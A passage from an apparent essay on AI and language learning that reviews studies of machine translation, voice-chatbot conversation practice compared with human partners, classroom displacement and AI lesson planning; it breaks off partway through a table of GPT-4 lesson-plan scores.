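But universities are deciding which degrees lead to jobs, and most people who learn a language never take a degree in it. *What do Americans think about language learning in U.S. schools?* (Smerkovich and Gubbala, 2026) reports a March 2026 survey of 3,507 US adults about learning a language other than English. Forty per cent said it was extremely or very important for children, 38% somewhat important and 21% not too or not at all important. Sixty per cent of immigrants chose one of the top two answers, compared with 36% of US-born adults. Many immigrants know what it is like to need a second language, but some may mainly want their children to keep the family's first one.

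### Who can rely on translation

Tourists can rely on AI translation to ask about platforms, prices and vegetarian dishes, because they can tolerate a delay and most mistakes do little harm. People who read manuals or foreign news can rely on it too, as long as they check the numbers wherever an error could be dangerous. Frey gives the example of small businesses in Nairobi or Dhaka that can use translation to bid for foreign contracts. Their realistic alternative is often no contract at all, so it makes little sense to compare them with fluent speakers.

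The case for relying on AI translation is weaker for anyone who wants a language for friendship or family. A man eating with his Italian in-laws wants to join in the conversation, but a translation gives him only what they said. Joining in also involves timing a joke or noticing that someone is offended, which is part of what linguists call interactional competence. Translation may still help him get to know them at first. Newser's *We may have to rethink foreign language classes* summarises a broader claim by the journalist Louise Matsakis that learning a language teaches people to understand nuances and even to see the world differently. That claim is harder to test, and it may not matter to a learner who only wants to book hotels.

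Nursing meets almost none of the conditions under which AI translation can replace unaided skill. A patient who has just had surgery might mumble that the pain has moved to her chest. The ward is noisy, the nurse cannot wait several seconds for each sentence, and she cannot tell whether the translation earbuds picked up "chest" correctly. Translation is much better than nothing if they share no language, but a nurse who works abroad has conversations like this every day and needs to understand most of them directly.

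Migrants face similar problems when they have something to lose. *Unmet Needs and Opportunities for Mobile Translation AI* (2020) describes interviews with nine people in the United States, most of whom had found work through community centres. One brought his son to a job interview to interpret. Another could use a translation app, but not well enough to stand up to her employer. Several had taken lower-level jobs than they had held before and blamed their English. The apps are far better now, so some of these people would manage more today, but they would still need employers who were willing to wait for the translation.

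A future language teacher will have to hear a pupil's mistake, work out why the pupil made it and say something useful before the lesson moves on. Schools still need these teachers. Education Week (2026) reports that 42.5% of US public schools found it very hard or impossible to fill their language teaching vacancies.

A future translator must be better than the machine to add anything to its output. *A technology-oriented mapping of the language and translation industry* (2026), which draws on 26 interviews, reports that agencies, clients and teachers of translation increasingly expect her to supervise the machine critically. *Sociotechnical Effects of Machine Translation* (2025) describes a splitting market in which cheap work is under threat but excellent translators remain in demand. In *AI来了，不止外语专业会消失* (2026), Ma Liang, a professor of government at Peking University, expects the same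 split in many professions. If these sources are right, a future translator needs more unaided skill than earlier translators did, and she may have fewer simple jobs to build it on.

Most learners do not know at 14 which of these people they will become. Someone who has relied on translation may decide at 25 to work as a nurse in Germany, and then have to learn quickly what takes most people years. The calculator argument is therefore riskier to apply to schoolchildren than to adults who already know what they want a language for.

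## How talking to an AI differs from talking to a person

Some people, such as nurses working abroad, need a language mainly for conversation, and many learners have nobody to practise with. They can talk to a voice chatbot for as long as they like. This gives them speaking practice, but conversation also requires them to start speaking at the right moment, answer quickly and sort out misunderstandings. Chatbots train some of these skills much better than others.

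### What a conversation demands

Suppose Lucía tells her flatmate Tom that the boiler "loses water". Tom says, "It's leaking?" and she answers, "Yes, it's leaking since Monday." He asks whether she has bled the radiators. She says, "Bled?" and he explains that it means letting the air out.

Lucía has to sense when Tom is about to finish speaking and to prepare her reply while she is still listening. Because the gap between turns is short, she practises finding words quickly. If she takes too long, Tom may answer for her or change the subject, so she also learns to keep her turn by saying "um" or "wait".

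Linguists use the term "repair" for anything speakers do to fix a problem in speaking, hearing or understanding. When Tom asks "It's leaking?", he checks what the learner meant and gives her the word she was missing. When she asks "Bled?", she practises noticing that she has not understood and admitting it, which is harder than nodding as if she had. If Tom had not understood her, she would have had to say the same thing another way.

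Lucía also repeats "leaking" straight after hearing it. This is uptake, a learner's reuse of words or structures that her partner has just used. She may still forget the word by the next day. Tom ignores her tense mistake ("it's been leaking since Monday"), as friends usually do. A chatbot would be more likely to correct it if she asked.

### The same task with a classmate and with an AI

*What Changes When the Interlocutor Is an AI?* (Scheinberg, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of conversation directly. The study recorded 78 students in their second or third year of German at two Belgian and two American universities. Each student did one spot-the-difference task in German with a classmate and another with a voice AI that ran on OpenAI's gpt-realtime model. The partners had slightly different versions of a haunted house and had to find the differences by talking. Some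 students spoke to the classmate first and others to the AI.

| Average per student | With a classmate | With the AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Length of conversation | 764 seconds | 608 seconds |
| Turns taken | 66.5 | 22.2 |
| Words per turn | 12.1 | 18.0 |
| Length of a turn | 7.7 seconds | 10.8 seconds |
| Share of the conversation spent speaking | 48% | 37% |
| Delay before answering | 0.32 seconds | 0.61 seconds |
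| Share of own turn spent pausing | 15% | 12% |

Students said more per turn with the AI than with a classmate, but they took only a third as many turns. Multiplying turns by words per turn gives about 400 words with the AI and 800 with a classmate.

These totals are rough. The researchers counted turns in every conversation but measured words per turn only where the student took at least eight turns, which left out 15 conversations with the AI and 6 with classmates. Multiplying two averages can also mislead, because students who took many turns probably kept them short. An estimate based on speaking time and speed gives about 580 words with a classmate and 375 with the AI. Students therefore said considerably less to the AI than to classmates, but perhaps more than half as much.

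Scheinberg and colleagues instructed the AI to keep to one or two sentences and give students time to respond, but it still took up more of the conversation than a classmate did. The AI conversations were also about two and a half minutes shorter.

Students took almost twice as long to start answering the AI as they took to answer a person, probably because the AI's turns were longer and contained more information. The real difference may be larger than the table shows, because the researchers left out answers that began before the partner had finished, and people often overlap like this in fast conversation.

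The smaller share of pauses could mean that students spoke more smoothly when nobody was competing for the turn. The software may also have contributed, because it treated a fifth of a second of silence as the end of a turn. When a student stopped to look for a word, the AI may have started replying, and her pause would then not count as part of her turn. Scheinberg and colleagues acknowledge that the software's timing may explain some of the differences.

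The differences in delay, share of time spent speaking and pauses went in the same direction at all four universities. The researchers describe talking to the AI as close to a supported monologue. That is useful practice for someone who has to give a presentation or explain a problem at length. A learner who gets lost when several friends are talking needs practice at joining in quickly, and learners got about three times as many chances to do that with a classmate as with the AI.

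### Picking up the partner's language

The AI was a better source of grammar for students to copy. Scheinberg and colleagues checked whether students first used a grammatical pattern soon after their partner had used it. They looked at patterns such as *mit dem Hund* (with the dog), where *mit* requires a particular form of the article.

When the researchers counted only reuse of the partner's 15 most recent grammar patterns, students reused 5.2 on average from the AI and 3.2 from a classmate. The difference remained after they adjusted for how much grammar each partner had supplied and how much the student had produced. They think the AI's complete, regular sentences were easier to copy than those of a classmate who breaks off and starts again. However, when they counted reuse from anywhere earlier in the conversation, the adjusted difference was small enough to be due to chance.

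The AI's advantage for vocabulary seems to come mostly from talking more, since the type of partner made no clear difference once the researchers allowed for the amount of talk. The AI used about 80 words that the student had not used when describing the picture alone beforehand, while classmates used about 36. Students picked up 9% of the AI's new words and 16% of their classmates'. In the first conversation, students picked up an average of 11.2 words with the AI and 8.6 with a classmate, a difference that could be chance. In the second, the averages were 4.6 and 2.6, a more reliable difference.

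Each student had only one conversation of each kind, and nobody tested them later on which words and patterns they remembered. Some of the apparent copying may also have come from the task, since two people describing similar haunted houses would need many of the same phrases anyway.

The classmates also had an advantage in timing because they sat together or talked on Zoom and could usually see each other, while the AI had only sound and a written description of its picture. A phone call between classmates would have been a fairer comparison. The researchers worked from transcripts, so they could not judge pronunciation or intonation.

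Most students liked the AI more after trying it. Those who paused less while talking to it were more satisfied, but satisfaction did not depend on how much of its language they reused. A learner may therefore be pleased with how smoothly she spoke without having learned much.

### When one side does not understand

Waring (2026), in *Developing Interactional Competence in the Era of ChatGPT*, looked more closely at what happens when a conversation goes wrong. Interactional competence is the ability to manage a conversation, including taking turns, responding in time and fixing problems. Waring compared 30 recordings of learners talking to ChatGPT with 30 of learners talking to proficient English speakers. Every conversation started from the premise that the two were classmates meeting on a Monday after the weekend.

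In one recording, ChatGPT asked a learner which opera they had seen, and the learner said *Moby-Dick*. After three seconds, ChatGPT replied that *La Bohème* was a classic and must have been incredible to see live. A person who had missed the name would normally have asked for it again, and the learner would have had to say it more clearly or explain the story.

ChatGPT was not very useful when learners asked for help or got stuck. One learner asked it to spell "genres", and it explained and spelled "thriller" instead. Another got stuck mid-sentence for three seconds, and ChatGPT replied that it sounded great. In one of the human conversations, by contrast, a learner struggling to describe the goods in Japanese outlet shops tried "leftover", and her partner suggested "it's not new".

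If an AI tutor carries on without asking what an unclear sentence means, it removes the negotiation of meaning that Long considered so helpful, and the learner may never find out that she was unclear.

Timing was also a problem. After one learner described a relaxing weekend at home, ChatGPT paused for 1.8 seconds before replying with warm praise. Between people, a silence that long often means the other person disagrees or has not understood. A learner who gets used to ignoring such silences with a chatbot could miss a colleague's disagreement or confusion.

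ChatGPT's replies were also less varied than the human partners'. It usually praised what the learner had said, gave a reason and asked another question. The human partners sometimes did this too, but they also said "oh, yes", asked short follow-up questions and showed surprise. Waring calls ChatGPT a perpetual cheerleader and a perpetual expert, because it approved of nearly everything and rarely said it didn't know something.

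Waring also found advantages over a normal lesson, where the teacher usually asks and a pupil answers. Learners could speak at length, choose topics, ask their own questions and tell ChatGPT to repeat itself. The proficient speakers gave them the same opportunities, but few learners can talk to one alone every day. She thinks ChatGPT suits learners with limited access to such speakers, especially if they already have basic English and are willing to take the initiative.

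Waring's examples show what kinds of failure occur but not how often. Her human partners were proficient speakers, and a nervous classmate might also pretend to understand. The ChatGPT recordings date from April 2025 to April 2026, and newer voice models may handle trouble better.

Setting up the conversation as a role-play may also help. Eguchi, Takizawa and colleagues (2025) had 75 university students in Japan do role-plays with human tutors and with an AI agent. They analysed 24 of the conversations in detail and found that the role-plays with the AI drew out some of the skills involved in interactional competence.

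### Who leads the conversation

A chatbot that teachers or researchers have designed for language practice can be better than ChatGPT at asking what a learner means instead of carrying on regardless. He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogue Act Patterns in GenAI-Mediated L2 Oral Practice*, studied one such chatbot at an international school in central China. Twelve pupils aged 14 to 15 talked to it for 35 minutes a week. It was instructed to keep the conversation going and give feedback on errors. In 70 conversations, it asked pupils for clarification 331 times, or nearly five times per conversation.

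Two experienced English teachers labelled each turn by its function, or "dialogue act", such as asking a question, agreeing or correcting an error. The chatbot's questions made up 31% of the labels, pupils' answers 27% and the chatbot's agreement 19%. Pupils asked only 110 questions, fewer than two per conversation. The chatbot led the talk much as a teacher does in class, and the pupils mostly answered.

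He and colleagues then found that the six pupils whose spoken English improved most had asked 75 questions, while the other six had asked 35. Asking questions may help because a learner has to choose the topic and build a kind of sentence she rarely needs when answering. It is equally possible that keen or confident pupils ask more questions and also learn faster.

The pupils who improved less asked the chatbot for clarification more often (83 times, compared with 45), probably because its English was too difficult for them. A slower or simpler partner might have helped. The difference does not show that asking for clarification is bad for learners.

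The conversations also differed in how the chatbot corrected errors. In 28 of the 35 conversations with the pupils who improved most, it signalled an error in an answer at least once and encouraged the pupil to fix it. It did so in only 15 of the other 35 conversations. There was no such difference for recasts or explicit corrections, which fits what Lyster and Ranta found about recasts in classrooms.

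Each group had only six pupils, so one or two talkative ones could account for much of this, and the researchers call their findings exploratory. The advice is still sensible and easy to try. A learner can tell a voice chatbot to keep its turns short, to ask when she is unclear, and to hint at her errors so that she can correct them herself. She should also check now and then that it has understood her. Scheinberg and colleagues' experience suggests that she may have to remind it to keep its turns short.

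### Whether learners speak better afterwards

A speaking test is a good way to measure what learners have gained, because they can't easily get help from a chatbot while talking to an examiner. Several researchers have compared learners who practised with AI to those who practised with people.

The longest practice was in an Iranian trial. In *AI-Powered Chatbots for English Conversation Practice*, Aliakbari, Barzan and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 60 intermediate students to two groups, balanced for gender, age and level of English. One group practised with Elsa AI, an app that corrects pronunciation, grammar, vocabulary and fluency. The other practised with classmates on similar topics. Both did three hours a week for 12 weeks. Examiners who did not know students' groups then gave everyone the speaking test from IELTS, a widely used English exam. Both groups improved, but the Elsa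 group improved more.

This design is strong in most respects because it gave both groups equal time and kept the examiners from favouring either. But Elsa corrected its users immediately, while the classmates had only a short training session and a marking guide to help them correct each other, and intermediate students often can't hear each other's mistakes. The result therefore supports practice with good correction over practice without it, but does not show that an AI is the better conversation partner. The final test was a week after the course ended, so it is unclear how long the advantage lasted.

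Hajmalek and Etedal (2026), in *The Effects of AI-Powered Chatbots vs. Synchronous CMC on Oral Proficiency*, randomly assigned 60 learners at an Iranian language institute to talk to a chatbot called Pi or to an instructor on video. Both groups were supposed to practise for about 15 minutes in each of 12 sessions over six weeks, or about three hours in all. At the end, the chatbot group averaged 4.67 out of 9 on the IELTS speaking scale, compared with 3.89 for the instructor group.

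That is a difference of more than 0.5 SD, which would be impressive if the groups had started level. But Hajmalek and Etedal adjusted the final scores for a general English placement test, not for the speaking test everyone had taken at the start, so some of the gap may have existed before anyone spoke to Pi. Even after their adjustment, the gap could be due to chance (p = 0.082). They also do not make clear whether learners met the instructor alone or in a group, where each learner would have had much less time to speak.

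Learners' observations about Pi were similar to what Waring saw in her transcripts. Of the ten chatbot users the researchers interviewed, seven mentioned that it lacked human spontaneity. One said it did not tell her when she was being too direct or informal. The chatbot group still ended up much more confident in its English than the instructor group, and the two groups differed more clearly in confidence than in speaking.

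Kintsurashvili, Pipia and Prado (2026), in *Integrating an AI chatbot to enhance English language speaking skills*, followed 40 first-year university students in a regular English course in Georgia for a 12-week semester. Half used Microsoft Copilot for role-plays, interviews and warm-up conversations in one of their four weekly hours of English. The others did similar tasks with the teacher and classmates. Three raters scored everyone's speaking before and after. The Copilot group rose from 4.0 to 6.6 points and the other group from 4.1 to 5.8.

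The Copilot group gained 0.9 points more than the comparison group, or about 0.4 SD. The researchers did not report a test of whether this difference was due to chance. They calculated the correlation between scores before and after, which shows only that the stronger students stayed stronger. But they also published every student's scores, and a test using those scores shows that a gap this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time.

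Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but there are others. The researchers do not report assigning students at random or say whether the raters knew who had used Copilot. Attendance and participation rose in the Copilot group, which the researchers attribute partly to excitement about the project. Some students also talked to Copilot in their free time, so they may have gained from the extra hours of English. The teacher gave help that a student using Copilot alone would not have, by monitoring the conversations, stepping in when Copilot's English was too advanced and helping students act on its feedback.

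Wang and Zou (2025), in *AI versus teachers and peers*, also found that speaking improved more with AI than with human teachers and classmates. Midway through an online course, their 103 Chinese learners of English got two AI tools, a teaching chatbot and a program that assessed their speaking, so it is hard to know how much each contributed.

These results are better than Scheinberg and colleagues' findings would suggest, since the students in that study said less to an AI than to a classmate. Immediate correction and well-formed sentences to copy may make up for speaking less. The tests may also favour chatbot practice. In an IELTS speaking test, a candidate answers an examiner's questions, often at length, and is marked on fluency, vocabulary, grammar and pronunciation, the same four things the Georgian raters scored. Talking to a chatbot is good preparation for such a test, but a student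 could do well and still be slow to join a conversation among friends.

### What an average of 67 studies adds

*Hype or hope?* (Wang, Bibauw and colleagues, 2026), a conference paper, is the largest summary of this research. It combines 67 studies from 2011 to 2025, with 4,544 participants. The studies covered chatbots, robots and computer-controlled characters in virtual reality. On average, interacting with them improved learners' language by 0.61 SD, and the true average probably lies between 0.48 and 0.74.

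LLM chatbots had the largest average effect, at 0.64, but the difference between them and older systems was not statistically significant. *Dialogue systems for language learning*, a 2022 meta-analysis of 17 studies, found an effect of 0.58 before LLM chatbots existed. LLM chatbots can talk about far more than older systems could, so the small difference is surprising. Perhaps most of the benefit comes from having to produce sentences, which even a limited chatbot requires. The newer studies may also have used harder tests or stronger comparison groups.

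Teenagers gained most, at 1.05 SD, compared with 0.54 for adults and 0.49 for children. A pupil who talks to a chatbot has to produce her own sentences and cannot hand in the chatbot's as her work, which may explain why these learners gained while the Chinese schoolchildren who used AI for homework did poorly in exams. The danger of over-reliance in speech is instead that she may come to depend on a partner that never interrupts, can usually follow her when she is unclear, and always responds with interest.

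Wang and colleagues found larger effects on delayed tests (0.92) than on immediate ones (0.58), which they take as a sign that the benefits last. Learners normally forget some of what they have practised, so it would be odd if their advantage grew after the practice stopped. The studies that included a delayed test may have had better teaching or longer courses. A fair comparison would follow the same learners from one test to the next.

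Effects were about 2.5 times as large when the test took the same form as the practice, such as speaking, as when the two differed. DeKeyser's experiment with the invented language would predict this. The result also suggests that learners may not get much better at parts of conversation that a chatbot rarely makes them practise. Researchers could test this by having learners talk to a stranger who interrupts, mishears and changes the subject, and scoring how well they cope.

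## Whether AI practice replaces classmates and teachers

The speaking trials mostly compared learners who talked to an AI with learners who talked to people, so the AI took a person's place by design. Outside a trial, a learner can do both. Lucía might rehearse her complaint about the boiler with a chatbot on the bus and then explain it to Tom more confidently, in which case the AI practice adds to her conversations with people. She might also ask the chatbot how to fix the boiler and never mention it to Tom, so that the chatbot replaces a conversation.

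Ten minutes of practice with an AI can replace conversation with classmates and teachers or add to it, depending on how a learner would otherwise have spent the time. A learner who would have been watching television loses no conversation. The concern that learners will talk less to each other is therefore about their time and habits, which speaking tests don't measure.

### Speaking time in a 45-minute lesson

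Displacement is easiest to see in a classroom, because lesson time is fixed. Suppose a teacher has 30 learners for 45 minutes and spends 15 minutes explaining and organising, which leaves 30 minutes for practice. If she questions the whole class, assume that learners speak for half of that time, one at a time. Assume that each learner speaks for 48% of the time in pair work and 37% in chatbot practice, the shares that Scheinberg and colleagues measured among university students of German. All of these numbers are illustrative assumptions, and a real class could differ a lot.

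| How the class spends the 30 minutes | Speaking time per learner | Time spent speaking to a person |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Teacher questions the whole class | 30 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Learners talk in pairs | 14 minutes | 14 minutes |
| Each learner talks to a chatbot | 11 minutes | None |
| 15 minutes in pairs, 15 with a chatbot | 13 minutes | 7 minutes |

Replacing whole-class questioning with the chatbot gives each learner over 20 times as much speaking time and takes away only half a minute of talk with a person. If the chatbot replaces pair work instead, she speaks slightly less and loses all her talk with people. A teacher who already uses a lot of pair work therefore has little reason to bring chatbots into the lesson to increase speaking time.

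Pair work does not always go so well. Teenagers who share a first language may finish the task in two minutes and spend the rest of the time chatting in that language. If a pair wastes more than about seven of the 30 minutes, learners using the chatbot get more speaking time, provided they stay on task. But thirty people talking to their phones in one room could confuse the speech recognition.

Chatbot practice at home does not take time from pair work in class. Fifteen minutes of it as homework would add five or six minutes of speaking.

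### Asking the AI before a classmate

The best-known evidence of displacement comes from computing students. Between June and October 2024, Hou, Man and colleagues interviewed 17 undergraduates at seven North American universities about how they get help (*All Roads Lead to ChatGPT*, 2025). Thirteen described asking classmates for help and getting it, directly or indirectly, from an AI. One student who never used AI asked friends for a hint, and they sent her code that ChatGPT had written. Another said she pasted classmates' questions into ChatGPT and passed on the answers, and they thanked her for helping.

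Eleven of the 17 had noticed effects on their learning community, such as isolation. One said that group chats that used to fill up with homework questions had gone quiet. These effects also reach students who avoid AI, since they cannot get help from a group where nobody answers any more.

Hou and colleagues call these accounts anecdotal. The interviewers asked students directly whether AI was affecting their community, which probably brought out more examples than they would have volunteered. People may also notice the change more readily in others than in themselves. One student said his peers had become less social and asked each other fewer questions, but that AI had affected him "only a little bit".

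All 17 were native English speakers studying computing, so the interviews are only indirect evidence about language classes. How much practice learners lose by asking a chatbot depends largely on which language they would have used with each other. Two Spanish speakers in Madrid would probably discuss their English homework in Spanish, so if they ask a chatbot instead, they lose company but hardly any English practice. Lucía's classmates in England may share only English with her, so when she asks a chatbot instead, she no longer has to ask her question in English.

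Asking someone for help also takes skill. One of the computing students said that with a person she had to read their tone and judge whether they were in a rush, while with ChatGPT she did not even have to be polite. Skipping this saves a native speaker some trouble, but a language learner misses practice in choosing between "Can you help me?" and "Sorry, have you got a minute?", which is hard to learn from a textbook.

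The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Hand in Hand* offers larger numbers but less detail. The American non-profit surveyed about 1,000 US high-school students on the 2024–25 school year. Half agreed that using AI in class made them feel less connected to their teacher. When they did not understand something, 38% said they would rather work with AI than with a teacher. That share was 25% in schools that used AI for few or no purposes and 52% in schools that used it for many.

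Displacement would produce this pattern, but it could also have other causes. Schools with overstretched teachers may turn to AI more, and their students may prefer AI because the teacher has no time for them. The answers about feeling less connected are harder to interpret. In schools that used AI for many purposes, 56% of students agreed, but so did nearly half of those in schools that used it little or not at all. Some students in this second group must have been giving an opinion about AI, because they had little experience with it in class. The questions covered school in general, not language lessons, and did not measure how much students talked to anyone.

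A much smaller survey suggests the opposite. *The Impact of Generative AI on Middle and High School Students* (2025) found that about a third of pupils hesitated to ask questions in class when they had no AI, and 54% felt they understood better with it. The paper concludes that pupils use AI to prepare questions for the teacher and that it does not replace her. However, it relied on self-reports from a small convenience sample. The two surveys may describe different pupils. One who is embarrassed to ask a basic question can ask a chatbot first and then ask the teacher a better one, while another gets an answer from the chatbot that seems good enough and never asks the teacher.

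### Anxiety and willingness to speak

Defenders of AI practice say that many learners already stay silent in class because they are afraid of making mistakes. Researchers call this fear foreign language anxiety. They also study "willingness to communicate", which is how ready a person is to start speaking in a second language when she could stay quiet. If talking to a chatbot makes learners less anxious and more willing to communicate, it might lead them to talk more with people.

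Wang and Zou studied 103 Chinese learners of English using questionnaires, three rounds of speaking tests and interviews. Learners' willingness to communicate and their opinion of their own ability rose more with AI than with human teachers and classmates. Anxiety is not listed among the things that AI improved more, which is surprising because lower anxiety is the usual explanation for the other gains. In interviews, however, learners said they felt more comfortable and secure speaking English to the AI.

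Learners got the AI tools midway through the course, so some of the increase may have come from learners getting used to the course. The course was also online, and online learners can feel isolated and may find it harder to relax with a teacher and classmates on a screen. A friendly in-person class might compare better with a chatbot.

How learners feel also depends on the chatbot. In *Investigating the impact of chatbot design features on affective variables*, Lee, Lee and Kim (2026) had undergraduate learners of English do tasks with three conversational agents that differed in personality (more or less engaging) and feedback (basic or enhanced). Learners then answered questions about their anxiety, enjoyment, curiosity and boredom, and their answers differed by agent. A finding that one app calms learners therefore may not apply to another. The experiment cannot fully separate the effects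 of personality and feedback, because three agents can cover only three of the four combinations.

In *Dynamicity of EFL learners' emotions and WTC in Human-AI interactions*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) followed six Chinese learners as they talked to Replika, a companion chatbot, and found that their emotions and willingness to communicate also fluctuated within a single conversation. A questionnaire that learners fill in afterwards reduces these changes to one score.

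### Whether confidence carries over to people

A learner can be relaxed with a chatbot because it is not a person, so she will not necessarily be relaxed when she talks to people. Researchers more often assume that this ease carries over than measure whether it does. *AI Chatbots and EFL Learners' Risk-Taking in Oral Communication* (2026), a review of research on learners' willingness to take risks when speaking, suggests only that chatbots with more open-ended and realistic tasks may better prepare learners to take the same risks in class.

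The closest test is Jeon and Lee's (2024) *The impact of a chatbot-assisted flipped approach on EFL learner interaction*, a study of 87 pupils aged 11 and 12 learning English in four classes at a South Korean primary school. All the pupils watched short videos at home before their lessons, three times a week for six weeks. Two classes then practised the dialogue from the video with a chatbot, which pointed out mistakes and continued until they gave a suitable answer. The other two read the dialogue aloud from a worksheet. In the lessons, pupils in all four classes did the same role-plays and discussions with their classmates.

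A researcher held a 10- to 15-minute conversation with each pupil before and after the six weeks, and two raters marked the recordings out of 20. After adjusting for the first test, Jeon and Lee reported averages of 11.07 for the chatbot classes and 9.49 for the worksheet classes. This gap probably overstates the benefit, because the chatbot classes started a point ahead and the adjustment, which would normally narrow the gap, barely changed the averages. The chatbot classes gained 3.1 points between the two tests, and the worksheet classes gained 2.5.

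Pupils also rated, on a seven-point scale, how much they had interacted with classmates during the course. The chatbot classes averaged 5.31 and the worksheet classes 4.64. This is evidence against the idea that AI practice replaces classmates, because pupils who practised with a chatbot at home felt that they talked more to each other at school. The researchers also report a significant difference in interaction with the teacher (5.02 and 4.60), but judging by their published averages and spreads, this difference could easily be due to chance. They did not measure how much pupils actually spoke in class.

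Of the 42 pupils who used the chatbot, 32 said in interviews that practising with it was enjoyable or less stressful, but only eight said it made them keener to talk to people. One of the eight wanted to find out whether friends and the teacher could also understand his or her English. Another 21 said that arriving prepared improved their time with the teacher and classmates. This benefit may matter more than being keener to talk.

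The researchers scripted these chatbots around the textbook, and nearly all the pupils were beginners. An LLM would allow freer conversation but might not stick to the phrases pupils need for the next lesson. The worksheet also gave no feedback, so the study cannot show that a chatbot prepares pupils better than, for example, a phone call with a classmate.

In a small comparison at Carnegie Mellon University in the United States, Bo Zhan taught beginners' Japanese to two groups in autumn 2024. Both groups practised speaking during part of a lesson and then in a 12-minute homework task. One group of 12 students practised with ChatGPT, and the other 11 students practised with each other. Two weeks after a first speaking test, Zhan tested everyone again in person. The ChatGPT group had improved more and averaged 68.6 points, compared with 58.4 for the other group.

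Confidence rose equally in both groups, so it seems to have come from speaking Japanese, whether with ChatGPT or a classmate. The scores are less certain because Zhan marked the recordings and had taught both groups. The students with ChatGPT could also easily have kept practising after the 12 minutes, while those who needed a classmate would have had to arrange it.

### Lessons that keep people talking

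The Korean lessons are one example of how a teacher can use AI without losing conversation. Learners rehearse alone, then have the same kind of conversation with a classmate who has also rehearsed, so neither spends the first five minutes looking for words. Rehearsal works best if learners can't just recite what they practised. For instance, a teacher could have them practise booking a hotel room with the chatbot, then in class give the "receptionist" a card saying that the hotel has lost the booking.

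AI can also help learners prepare what they will say, though this can be risky. In *AI as a debate coach* (Huang, 2026), students who used AI to prepare for a debate rated it most effective for refining speeches, finding evidence and developing arguments, and least helpful for practising delivery. Practising delivery with classmates instead would suit these students. However, a student who has AI refine her speech until it is no longer her own English may end up reading it out, and then she has practised neither writing nor conversation. She would do better to have the AI argue against her and work out the replies herself.

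Several learners can also share one chatbot. If three of them have to agree on what to ask it, they talk to each other between its turns, and they can discuss its long replies. The Nigerian students who improved their English with Copilot worked in pairs, but no group in that trial used it individually, so the trial does not show whether sharing helped. Sharing can fail when the most fluent learner does all the talking or the group accepts whatever the chatbot suggests. The teacher could prevent some of this by giving the phone to the quietest learner.

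Teachers can also reserve lessons for conversation and move other work home. Tutton and Cohen (2025), in *Reconceptualizing the Role of the University Language Teacher*, recommend limiting technology in class and teaching students to use AI outside it. In their example, students of French watch a short video on the past tense before the lesson, work out the pattern and try it on some verbs. In class, they ask questions, practise with the teacher and talk to each other. The paper is an essay and does not test this approach. The Korean study cannot test it either, because all four classes moved part of the teaching home, which left no class for comparison.

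### What a teacher or classmate adds

Tutton and Cohen argue that AI cannot take over the social side of teaching, however good it becomes. They are nearly certain that future chatbots will hesitate, interrupt and react emotionally much as people do. But they say an AI cannot share the frustrations and successes of being a learner in the room, and that learners will know this at some level. They rely on self-determination theory, which holds that motivation depends on feeling in control, capable and connected to others. A chatbot can help learners feel in control by letting them pick the topic, and capable by correcting them, but Tutton and Cohen think connection has to come from people.

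In the speaking trials, learners who practised with AI did as well as those who practised with people, or better, which casts doubt on the idea that learners need classmates to improve. But the longest of those trials lasted 12 weeks, and many of the learners were also taking a course with a teacher. Learning a language takes years, and learners who make friends in class may have more reason to come back the next year, an effect that a short trial would not detect.

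Tutton and Cohen also acknowledge the limits of practising with classmates. Students often don't correct each other because they are unsure of their own English or don't want to seem arrogant. The corrections they do make are mostly about vocabulary. Pairs also work badly when one person dominates. These are good reasons to get corrections from a teacher or an AI, and to value pair work for the experience of talking to someone face to face.

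Learners do not seem to be replacing people with chatbots as readily as critics fear. In *Effectiveness of brief prompting instruction in AI-assisted communicative practice* (2026), Czech learners of English completed tasks better and had fewer misunderstandings after a short lesson on how to instruct a chatbot, but they were still dissatisfied with it compared with talking to a person. Tutton and Cohen cite research by Fryer and colleagues in which learners' interest in speaking tasks fell over time with a chatbot but not with a human partner, though interest in the chatbot tasks recovered slightly after five months. Learners who were interested in talking to people were the most interested in chatbots. The chatbots Fryer and colleagues used predate LLMs, so interest may last longer with today's.

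Chatbot practice can replace conversation with people only if the learner has people to talk to. A pensioner teaching himself Finnish in a small Spanish town has no class and no Finnish neighbours, so an hour with a chatbot doesn't replace any conversation. Jeon and Lee note that learners in South Korea have few chances to speak English outside school. Chatbots cannot offer human connection, but that objection matters less for such learners, who might otherwise not speak the language at all.

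The benefit of AI practice is less certain for learners who could find a human partner with some effort. Chinese students abroad live among speakers of the language they are learning, but some are too anxious to approach them. *Can AI Reduce Acculturative Stress* (2026) presents AI speaking practice as a private rehearsal for real encounters and a supplement to human contact. The practice could equally make these students more comfortable staying in their rooms. Researchers could test this by giving a chatbot to a random half of a group of new arrivals and recording how many minutes a week everyone spends talking to local people over a year. None of the studies described here measured conversation in this way.

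Schools and universities can also replace human conversation with AI practice. Tutton and Cohen write while universities are closing language courses and cutting teaching hours, and administrators can point to chatbots as a cheap substitute. A learner who prefers a chatbot can return to a conversation class later only if the university still offers one.

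## How AI lesson planning affects teachers' methods and skills

Many teachers now plan lessons with AI. Critics worry that this will make lessons more alike, and that teachers will lose the ability to plan by themselves or never acquire it.

### How lessons could become alike

Suppose Clare, who teaches beginner Spanish, has twenty minutes to prepare a lesson and asks a chatbot for a 45-minute plan on ordering food. LLMs tend to produce what was common in their training text, so the plan probably has a list of food words, pictures, a matching exercise and a role-play with a waiter. It looks reasonable, so she uses it unchanged.

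If a thousand other Spanish teachers make the same request, their lessons will probably have much the same structure. Without AI, they would have drawn on their own training, a colleague's worksheets or a cookery programme they liked, and their lessons would have differed more. Clare can avoid this by describing her class in detail, asking for a particular method or rewriting what she gets.

*Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which people who used ChatGPT each came up with more ideas, but the group's ideas became more alike because ChatGPT suggested similar ones to different people. Clare's own lessons might therefore become more varied, which would benefit her pupils, and she may not notice that Spanish lessons across the country are becoming more alike.

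### Fifty plans for a Spanish lesson

For an early study, *ChatGPT in foreign language lesson plan creation* (2024), Alex Dornburg and Kristin Davin wrote five prompts for a Spanish lesson, each more detailed than the last, and gave each one to GPT-4 ten times in separate chats. They checked the 50 plans against 25 criteria from their university's training course for language teachers, such as whether the warm-up uses what pupils already know. A plan earned one point for each criterion it met.

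| Prompt | What it added | Average score out of 25 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A general request for a lesson plan | 20.1 |
| 2 | A definition of the pupils' level | 21.2 |
| 3 | The university's lesson plan template | 19.8 |
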